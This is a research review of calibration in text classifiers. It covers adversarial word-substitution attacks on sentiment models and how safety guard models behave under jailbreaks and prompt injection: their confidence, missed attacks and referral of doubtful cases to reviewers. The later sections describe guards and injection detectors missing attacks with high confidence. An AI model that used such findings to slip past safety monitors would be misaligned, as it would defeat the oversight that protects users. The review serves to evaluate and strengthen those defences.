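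If an edit destroys a review's meaning, the text no longer supports either label, so the classifier's probability for "positive" should return to the share of positive reviews in the data, say 0.50. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) cut one negative review down to "a–n won do to franchise." RoBERTa labeled both the original and the cut version negative with 99.96% confidence.

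If the edit reverses the meaning, the probability of "positive" should fall to about 0.05, so the ideal classifier answers "negative" with about 0.95 confidence. Yin and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that most new movies have a "bright" sheen. An attack changed "bright" to "bad", so the classifier should confidently answer "negative".

Confidence should therefore ideally drop by 0.45 on destroyed text and not at all on the rest. Whether an average drop of 0.10 is too small depends on how many of the texts still make sense.

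### Relabelling the attacks that a detector missed

Yin and colleagues wanted to know why ADDMU, their detector based on dropout and masking, caught some attacks much less often than others. They paid three crowd workers per review to label altered reviews as positive or negative, then compared the examples ADDMU caught with those it missed. The last column of the table is a new calculation that excludes reviews given the opposite label and assumes the relabelled reviews were a fair sample. All figures are percentages.

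| Dataset and attack | Opposite label, caught | Opposite label, missed | Detection rate, all | Detection rate, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9 | 36.0 | 67.1 | 74 |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6 | 59.7 | 45.9 | 65 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1 | 41.1 | 78.7 | 83 |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 78 |

On SST-2, BAE seemed much harder to detect than TextFooler, with a gap of 21 points, but the gap shrinks to 9 without the reversed reviews. BAE picks words that fit the context, and "bad" fits before "sheen" about as well as "bright" does. Yin and colleagues suggest that such texts resemble ordinary training texts of the other class, which would explain why a detector that looks for odd inputs does not flag them.

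The comparison lacks a control for how often people disagree with the labels of unaltered reviews. In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), they disagreed 11% of the time. The 13% among the caught SST-2 examples may therefore be mostly ordinary disagreement, but the 60% among the missed BAE examples is far too high to explain this way.

### What outdated labels do to the metrics

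An invented test shows how reversed reviews distort several metrics at once. An attacker alters 100 reviews, and the classifier responds in three ways:

| Reviews | Meaning | Classifier's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Kept | Unchanged | 0.80 |
| 36 | Kept | Changed | 0.60 |
| 24 | Reversed | Changed | 0.95 |

Every clean review has a confidence of 0.90. The researchers can score the altered reviews with their original labels or with new labels from readers:

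| | Original labels | Readers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 64% |
| Calibration gap | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Error-ranking AUROC | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Detection AUROC | 0.76 | 1.0, without reversed reviews |

The classifier's outputs are the same in both columns. With the original labels it looks badly overconfident and poor at ranking its errors, because its 24 most confident answers count as mistakes. With the readers' labels, its confidence ranks every error below every right answer. (An operator who wants to find all tampering would keep the reversed reviews in the detection test.)

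Outdated labels can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If an edit reverses a review's sentiment and the classifier's prediction stays the same, the test records a failed attack and a correct prediction, even though the prediction is now wrong.

### How often published attacks keep the meaning

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the Genetic attack, reported that people still classified the attack's altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. In a stricter test, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers both versions and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the original meaning. Ten workers judged each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. Genetic averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both below the researchers' standard of 4 ("agree"). Morris and colleagues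 warn that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

They then built TF-adj, the strict version of TextFooler that Yoo and colleagues later put in their benchmark. It raises the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a sentence similarity of 0.98 and adds a grammar checker.

| Dataset | Meaning rating | Attack success against BERT |
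|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The fall in success doesn't mean that every lost attack had changed the meaning, since strict filters also reject some good edits. The ratings are also noisy. For the original attacks, the most popular of the five options got only about five of the ten votes on average.

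Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people about the label instead of the meaning. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews from the same three sources without seeing the other version. They gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 71.9% of altered ones. The rate was 55.4% for reviews altered by BAE, which is close to guessing, and 85.9% for those altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews.

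TextFooler can change a review's meaning without changing its correct label, because the review may say something different about the cast and still be full of praise. For a sentiment classifier, the relevant test is whether the label still fits. Hauser and colleagues' much worse figures concern the meaning of substituted words, so they don't imply that nearly all the labels were wrong.

Readers seem more likely to recognize the original label of an altered text when the text is longer. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) attacked a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews. Readers still saw the original sentiment in 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 82% of BAE's. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" and the classifier switched to "positive", but readers still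 gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative.

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. Perhaps a classifier should be unsure about some of those texts.

Their results also show that a test set of only successful attacks contains a higher proportion of outdated labels than the full set of attempts, because edits that changed the classifier's answer were more likely to change the readers' answer too. BAE preserved the sentiment in 97% of its failed attacks and 82% of its successful ones. When people wrote the word substitutions themselves, the figures were 90% and 58%.

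### Reversed or merely unreadable

When readers can only choose "positive" or "negative", their answers can't show whether an edit reversed a text's sentiment or made it unreadable. The 55.4% for BAE could arise if 43% of its reviews were reversed and people read those as reliably as unaltered ones, or if 86% were unreadable and people guessed at random on them. An ideal classifier would stay confident on the reversed reviews but become unsure on the unreadable ones.

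*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. For each team, pairs of contestants and organisers compared 100 successful attacks with the originals and judged whether the altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 318 altered texts that preserved the meaning (47%), 246 that changed it (36%) and 116 that made no sense (17%). These shares are approximate because the counts add up to 680, more than the 600 pairs in the overview. The organisers used fact-checking claims because small edits can easily change whether a claim is true, so the shares may be quite different for film reviews.

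One team's results were much worse than the average. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report that judges found that only 7% of their altered texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The same attack had scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity for this task. The team suspects that its language model proposed antonyms and other words that fit the sentence but changed its meaning, and that deleting words produced much of the nonsense.

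Filtering out odd-looking text would mainly remove nonsense. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* that attack success fell sharply when they barred texts that an anomaly detector flagged as unnatural. But they also note that putting "not" before "happy" reverses a sentence's meaning and still reads naturally.

Recent papers test altered text on human readers in different ways. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), people answer questions about altered passages and may leave the answer blank, which distinguishes unanswerable questions from wrong answers. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers could identify research papers altered by BERT-Attack only half the time, no better than chance. That result concerns whether people notice the edits, and a reader can easily miss a changed word in a long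 paper even if it reverses a finding.

*LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge instead of human readers, which is much cheaper. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original short film reviews correctly, but rated only 61% to 66% of the altered ones as keeping their label, depending on the attack. However, edits that mislead a classifier may also mislead GPT-4o, so a disagreement between the two doesn't establish how a person would label the text.

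### Sentences with no meaning left

Gupta and colleagues studied the destroyed case on its own. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five datasets for three tasks: entailment, paraphrase detection and sentiment. They then applied nine transformations:

- Three sort the words alphabetically, reverse them or shuffle them. A fourth, for tasks with two texts, replaces one text with a sorted copy of the other.
- Three find the half of the words that matter least to the classifier, then drop them, replace them with random words or replace them with repeats of an important word. A fourth, again for pairs, reduces one text to the most important word of the other.
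- The last generates text with a crude translation system trained only on examples of one label.

Crowd workers judged 100 outputs of each transformation, with three workers judging each sentence. In the table, agreement is the share of texts for which RoBERTa's prediction did not change. All figures are percentages.

| Transformation | Meaningless to people | Agreement, MNLI | Confidence, MNLI | Agreement, SST-2 | Confidence, SST-2 |
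|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 94.1 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 83.3 | 99.3 |
| Reverse | 95.6 | 76.9 | 94.2 | 82.5 | 99.3 |
| Shuffle | 94.2 | 79.4 | 94.9 | 84.8 | 99.2 |
| Drop | 85.8 | 69.4 | 94.0 | 82.5 | 99.3 |
| Replace | 91.2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 78.1 | 99.2 |
| Repeat | 100.0 | 49.7 | 90.5 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| Translation system | 79.9 | 57.0 | 95.1 | 75.2 | 98.4 |
| Chance | | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

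Workers called only 7.8% of intact sentences meaningless. Gupta and colleagues also asked people to reconstruct the destroyed texts and then classify them. Their accuracy fell from 77% to 35% on MNLI and from 83% to 49% on SST-2, both near chance.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a reliable model's answers on altered text should match its original answers only by chance. That seems too strict for sentiment, because a review whose words have been sorted still contains words like "dull". A RoBERTa model trained only on shuffled reviews classified 92% of intact reviews correctly, compared with 94% after normal training. Shuffled words therefore still provide evidence about the label, even if people struggle to use it.

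The agreement scores allow a rough estimate of how confident the classifier should have been. It was right on 94.0% of the intact SST-2 reviews and kept its answer on 83.3% of the sorted ones, so it must have given between 77% and 89% of the sorted reviews their original label. Its confidence should therefore have been above 50% but well below the actual 99.3%. An operator who wants to know whether a text makes sense to a reader would need a different measure, even if the confidence score were calibrated.

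They also tried three ways of improving calibration on MNLI: label smoothing, which trains on softened labels; focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right; and temperature scaling. ECE fell from 0.11 to 0.06 with label smoothing, 0.05 with focal loss and 0.09 with temperature scaling, but agreement on the reordered texts stayed between 80% and 82%.

Gupta and colleagues infer that calibration doesn't help with meaningless text. Agreement can't test this for temperature scaling, because temperature doesn't change predictions. Their later experiment with a confidence threshold is a better test. After temperature scaling, the threshold identified 58% of the destroyed texts on MNLI and 36% on SST-2, and accuracy on intact text fell by nearly four points on both. The calibrated confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but not enough to filter the texts well.

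Adding "invalid" as an extra class worked much better. The classifier labelled 97% of destroyed texts as invalid on MNLI and 96% on SST-2, and its accuracy fell by less than two points on each. But its training had included all nine transformations. A model trained with sorted texts as the only invalid examples caught 99.8% of reversed texts, 49% of those from the translation system and 29% of those with dropped words.

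## Guard models under attack and the value of referral

When a guard model makes a mistake, it lets a harmful request through or blocks a harmless one. An operator can limit the damage by referring doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model, but this works only if the guard tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Most evaluations report accuracy or similar measures, which don't show how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy or how much referral would help.

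### Calibration of nine released guards

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets, computing confidence from the label tokens. Six of the guards classify prompts, and all nine classify responses. No guard was well calibrated on average. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%.

They conclude that guards tend to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. But their appendix lists six guards that are overconfident and three that are not, MD-Judge and both versions of Aegis-Guard.

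They also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety measures. The jailbreaks came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table compares the guards' ECE, in percent, on these jailbreaks and on plain HarmBench requests.

| Guard | Plain harmful prompts | Attacked prompts | Responses to attacked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
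| Llama-Guard2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 13.1 |

ECE rose sharply under attack for Llama-Guard2, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard. It hardly changed for the first Llama-Guard and fell for both versions of Aegis-Guard, but these three were already badly calibrated on plain prompts. The comparison is rough because the plain and attacked prompts come from different parts of HarmBench. All six guards had a lower ECE when classifying responses than when classifying attacked prompts, possibly because a jailbreak changes the prompt more than the style of the answer.

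### What an F1 of 92.8% implies

WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% on attacked prompts is surprising because its F1 on them was 92.8%. F1 limits how many mistakes a guard can have made. Let TP be the number of harmful prompts it flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of harmless prompts it flags. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For a given F1, the error rate is highest when the guard has no correct "safe" answers to add to the total. This gives

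$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{2(1-F_1)}{2-F_1}$$

which is 13.4% for an F1 of 92.8%.

The error rate limits how much overconfidence can contribute to the ECE. Confidence can't exceed 1, so within any bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Over all bins, overconfidence can therefore contribute at most 13.4 points. The other 21.5 points, most of WildGuard's high ECE, would have to come from underconfidence, meaning that the model was right more often than its confidence implied.

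However, this conclusion holds only if the F1 and the ECE describe the same predictions, and other results in the paper suggest that they don't. One is the effect of temperature scaling, which Liu and colleagues say smoothed overconfident predictions. If WildGuard had been mostly underconfident on the attacked prompts, lowering its confidence should have raised the ECE, but it fell slightly, from 34.9% to 34.3%.

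A second correction, contextual calibration, gives stronger evidence. It measures a guard's bias by running the guard on a blank input. Llama-Guard2 labelled a single space "safe" with a probability of 98.9%. The method divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank input, which multiplies Llama-Guard2's odds of "unsafe" by about 90.

On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, Llama-Guard2 missed 8%. It flagged the other 92, so it must have given "unsafe" a probability of at least 0.5 on each before the correction and at least 0.989 after it. These 92 prompts can therefore add only about one point to the corrected ECE, and the eight misses can add at most eight points. The corrected ECE should be no more than about 9%, but the paper gives 15.0%. For WildGuard on the attacked prompts, the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 14%, assuming that all of them count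 as harmful, but the paper gives 26.2%.

The error rates and the ECEs therefore probably come from different predictions. Perhaps the labels came from generated text and the confidences were computed separately. A plot of confidence against accuracy on the attacked prompts would help settle this, but the paper has none. It is safer to treat WildGuard's 34.9% as a sign that something is wrong with its probabilities or its error count than as proof of overconfidence or underconfidence.

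Contextual calibration lowered the ECE on attacked prompts for five of the six guards. Unlike temperature scaling, it changes decisions. A guard that favours "safe" on a blank input flags more text after the correction, which helps on a set of harmful prompts but can hurt on other sets. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 5.0% to 25.5%. The sixth guard, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, favours "unsafe" on a blank input, so the correction made it flag less, and its ECE on attacked prompts rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

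Temperature scaling reduced Llama-Guard2's ECE more when the temperature was fitted on data from the set being tested. A temperature fitted on XSTest lowered the ECE on another set of prompts only slightly, from 26.8% to 26.0%, while one fitted on 100 examples from that set's training data lowered it to 19.9%.

### Misses with high confidence

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) looked only at the attacks that detectors missed. Its three detectors screen for prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that an AI application reads, such as an email. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that 99% of harmless prompts scored below, then kept it fixed on other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, so a threshold that suited the original prompts could miss nearly all attacks in other text.

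The detectors assigned missed attacks an average probability of being harmless between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. This is partly because an attack counts as missed only if its attack probability is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, every missed attack must have a probability of being harmless above 0.95. Lowering the threshold makes the misses look more confident, even if the scores stay the same.

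An operator who reviews only inputs with middling scores, say between 0.1 and 0.9, would still see none of these misses. But if attacks tend to score slightly higher than harmless text, even when both score near zero, an operator who reviewed the highest-scoring tenth of accepted inputs might find many of the attacks.

The usual ECE can hide such misses. One detector had an ECE of 0.062 on a test set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The attacks made up only 7% of the set, and 7% of 0.907 is about 0.06, so they could account for nearly all of the overall error. With a smaller share of attacks, the overall ECE would have been even lower, although the detector would have missed the same proportion of them.

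Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried to reduce overconfidence by changing how a guard reaches its answer. Most guards read a text and predict a label. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well a language model can restore them, first when the text carries the label "unsafe" and then when it carries the label "safe". If $s$ is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, the probability of "unsafe" is

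$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Every hidden word contributes to this score, so a few alarming words should have less influence on it. By default, the method scores three random selections of hidden words under each label, so it needs six passes where an ordinary guard needs one.

LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875 over seven datasets, compared with 0.1384 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 came much closer, with an average of 0.0951, but was a weaker classifier. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE of the 13 guards on only one of the seven datasets, but it had the best average because it was never among the worst.

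ECE also depends heavily on how researchers run a guard. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, while *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Much of the gap may come from Lek and colleagues' use of the guard's "strict" mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe. The gap is several times larger than LLaDA-Guard's lead over any of its main competitors.

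Lek and colleagues also measured how often each guard was wrong with a confidence above 90%. They show the results only in a plot, where LLaDA-Guard has one of the lowest rates and Qwen3Guard has a much higher one. This rate is closer to what an operator needs than ECE is, but it leaves out how many answers have such high confidence. Suppose one guard gives 80% of its answers with a confidence above 90%, and confident mistakes make up 2% of all its answers. If the operator accepts only the confident answers and sends the rest to a reviewer, 2.5% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Another guard might make confident mistakes on only 1% of texts but be this confident on only 10%. Then 10% of its accepted answers would be wrong, and 90% of the cases would go to a reviewer.

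A high temperature can also reduce the number of confident mistakes without making the scores any better at ranking mistakes below correct answers. To show that LLaDA-Guard's scores are better for referral, Lek and colleagues would need to report its risk-coverage curve. They don't claim that LLaDA-Guard resists jailbreaks adapted to its method.

### Referring the least certain half

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both calibration and error ranking. Six general-purpose language models each decided whether to flag the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. The last column of the table divides AURC by the error rate, which is the AURC expected from a random ranking.

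| Model | Error rate | ECE | AURC | AURC as share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 0.126 | 0.048 | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 0.168 | 0.082 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 0.195 | 0.096 | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 0.197 | 0.137 | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 0.127 | 0.246 | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 0.368 | 0.300 | 65% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo had almost the same ECE, but OLMo's AURC was five times as high. Some of that gap comes from OLMo's higher error rate, but its confidence also separated mistakes from correct answers less well. An operator choosing between them by ECE would have had no reason to prefer either. Fitting a temperature to each model cut its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing which cases it would refer.

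When a reviewer took the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the average error rate on the other half was 15%, compared with 26% on all items. In a set of 100 items with about 26 mistakes, the reviewer would receive 18 or 19 of them, compared with about 13 if the 50 items were chosen at random. More than a quarter of the mistakes would still go unreviewed.

A dedicated guard did better in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). The guard, ResponseGuard, checks answers about both text and images. Referring the least confident half of cases cut its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%, so about 84% of its mistakes were among the referred cases. This shows that the guard's confidence ranks cases well. The guard is also well calibrated, and the paper attributes the result to that, but calibration can't be the whole explanation. Temperature scaling lowered the guard's ECE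 from 4.3% to 1.5%, and with two classes it doesn't change which half of the cases goes to the reviewer.

These averages don't show which kind of mistake a model makes. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo flagged 10% and missed 54%. On real traffic, where most requests are harmless, people reviewing the text Llama flagged would spend much of their time releasing harmless text. OLMo's total error rate would be much lower than in the balanced test, but the model would still miss about half of the harmful items. Hu found that dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content of kinds they were not designed to cover.

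Some cases may deserve review even when the guard's label matches the one in the dataset. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that a model's confidence can be higher on posts that people disagree about. If the guard refers only its least confident cases, human reviewers could then miss satire and reclaimed slurs. Measuring errors against a single correct label would not reveal this problem, so the paper recommends checking referral scores against disagreement between human raters.

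### Scores from a second model

For companies that receive only a guard's decision, Faulkner and colleagues trained other models to predict whether that decision was right. These models take the text and the guard's decision as input, without access to the guard's internal workings. Their scores don't measure the guard's own uncertainty, so accurate predictions don't show that the guard became less certain when it was wrong.

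They tested this on three guards and 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. Each dataset in turn served as the test, and the second model learned only from the other twelve. The best results for calibration and ranking came from Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, when it scored the decisions of GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Its ECE was 0.206 and its error-ranking AUROC 0.781. (The paper's text attributes the ECE of 0.206 to the Granite guard, but its table gives 0.230 for that one.)

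The second model's scores were poorly calibrated but still ranked mistakes fairly well. For the three guards, the best rankings cut AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. The operator could keep 24–36% of the guards' decisions at an error rate of 10%, and 38–52% at 15%. At the 10% rate, an operator using Qwen3Guard could keep about 36 decisions in 100, of which three or four would be wrong, but would have to send the other 64 for review.

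A good overall ranking did not guarantee a useful threshold. Faulkner and colleagues also tried a version for companies that can't let even a model read their users' text. It replaced each text with a noisy string of ones and zeros and still lowered AURC by 18% to 35%. But at an error rate of 10%, it kept only 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guards' decisions. Most of the improvement was at error rates above 10%, which would not help an operator with that limit.

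With only two labels, predicting that the guard is wrong is the same as predicting the opposite label. The second model, Phi-4, is therefore a second classifier, and much of the benefit may come from Phi-4's own knowledge of what is harmful. Reversing the decisions that Phi-4 judged wrong would have raised accuracy from 58% to 73% for Granite, from 68% to 76% for Qwen3Guard and from 69% to 76% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The gap between the most and least accurate guards would have shrunk from 11 points to about three.

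This doesn't make the method less useful, but it means an operator should compare it with running a stronger guard on every input, which might achieve the same result, and with using the guard's own confidence. All three guards have public weights, so Faulkner and colleagues could have computed that confidence, but they treated the guards as black boxes. Their results therefore can't show whether a second model finds mistakes better than the guard's own probabilities do.

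### Thresholds on new kinds of input

Faulkner and colleagues calculate the shares they report from risk-coverage curves, which require correct labels for the test data, but an operator must choose a threshold before seeing labels for the new traffic. Most mistakes may still get the lowest scores, but the score below which the error rate becomes unacceptable can change. Faulkner and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as estimates of accuracy.

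Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate, provided that later inputs resemble those examples. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applies this to jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation. When the researchers set the threshold using only 10 of their 13 kinds of attack, the guarantee sometimes failed, depending on the underlying classifier. They consider the method fairly robust overall, but failures on new kinds of attack make the guarantee much weaker.

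Pham and colleagues tried to make the confidence score itself more stable. They took 1,000 safety cases and wrote each one in several forms, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent using tools. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on all of them. For a text with confidence $c$, let $r$ be the average probability that the guard gives the correct label on other versions of the same case. Their training adds the penalty

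$$0.2\,\max(0,\ c - r - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\ r - c - 0.05)^2$$

If the guard has a confidence of 0.95 on one version but gives the correct label a confidence of only 0.60 on the others, the penalty is 0.018. If the two numbers are reversed, the penalty is 0.009, so the penalty for overconfidence is twice the penalty for underconfidence. The guard therefore learns to be less confident about cases it handles inconsistently.

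For the referral test, they compared this guard, UniGuard, with a version trained without the penalty. They tuned a confidence threshold for each guard on held-out cases, with each threshold set to accept at least 80% of them, then applied the same thresholds to three benchmarks with new formats or safety policies. ATBench contains logs of AI agents, and the other two require judging whether behaviour breaks a given rule. All figures are percentages.

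| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the penalty** | | | |
| ECE | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Cases accepted | 34.1 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| F1, all cases | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 |
| F1, accepted cases | 87.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| **With the penalty** | | | |
| ECE | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Cases accepted | 73.3 | 78.4 | 75.9 |
| F1, all cases | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| F1, accepted cases | 75.0 | 67.2 | 82.3 |

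With the penalty, the share of accepted cases stayed near the intended 80%. Without it, the share fell to about 40% or less, so reviewers would have received roughly 60% of the cases or more. An operator with only enough staff to review 20% could not have kept up.

But the version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it accepted. Pham and colleagues give no error rates, and the F1 scores only loosely limit what those rates could be. On ATBench, the error rate among accepted cases could be as high as 22% without the penalty and 40% with it, but both could be much lower. The F1 scores also cover different shares of the cases, so they don't show which guard's confidence better separates its mistakes from its correct answers. Testing that would require raising UniGuard's threshold until it accepted only 34% of ATBench and comparing the two guards there, or drawing both risk-coverage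 curves.

The drop in accepted cases could count in favour of the version without the penalty. Its confidence fell on unfamiliar formats, as people hope it will, and it referred more cases for review. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the operator wants a stable share of accepted cases, which keeps the reviewers' workload predictable, or a stable error rate among those cases, which protects users. UniGuard kept the share stable, but its results don't establish that the error rate was stable too.

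The experiment also doesn't show that recalibration alone would have kept the workload stable. If Pham and colleagues had applied temperature scaling to the version without the penalty and then retuned its threshold, it would have accepted exactly the same cases, however much the ECE improved, because there are only two classes. Their training must have changed how the guard's confidence on new formats compares with its confidence on familiar ones.

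Calibration matters more directly when an operator sets the threshold from costs. In the earlier example, where a review cost 1 unit and a mistake cost 3, the operator should accept answers with at least a two-thirds chance of being right. A threshold of 0.67 does this only if answers scored 0.67 are still right about 67% of the time on new text. UniGuard's ECE of 6% to 10% makes that more plausible than an ECE of 25% to 38% would. CorrectGuard's ECE is 21% at best, so its scores would be risky to use this way, although they rank decisions well enough to help an operator who reviews a fixed share of them.

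Even a fairly well-calibrated guard may gain little from referral. On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard referred about 22% of cases, yet its F1 on the rest was only 2.4 points higher than on the whole set.
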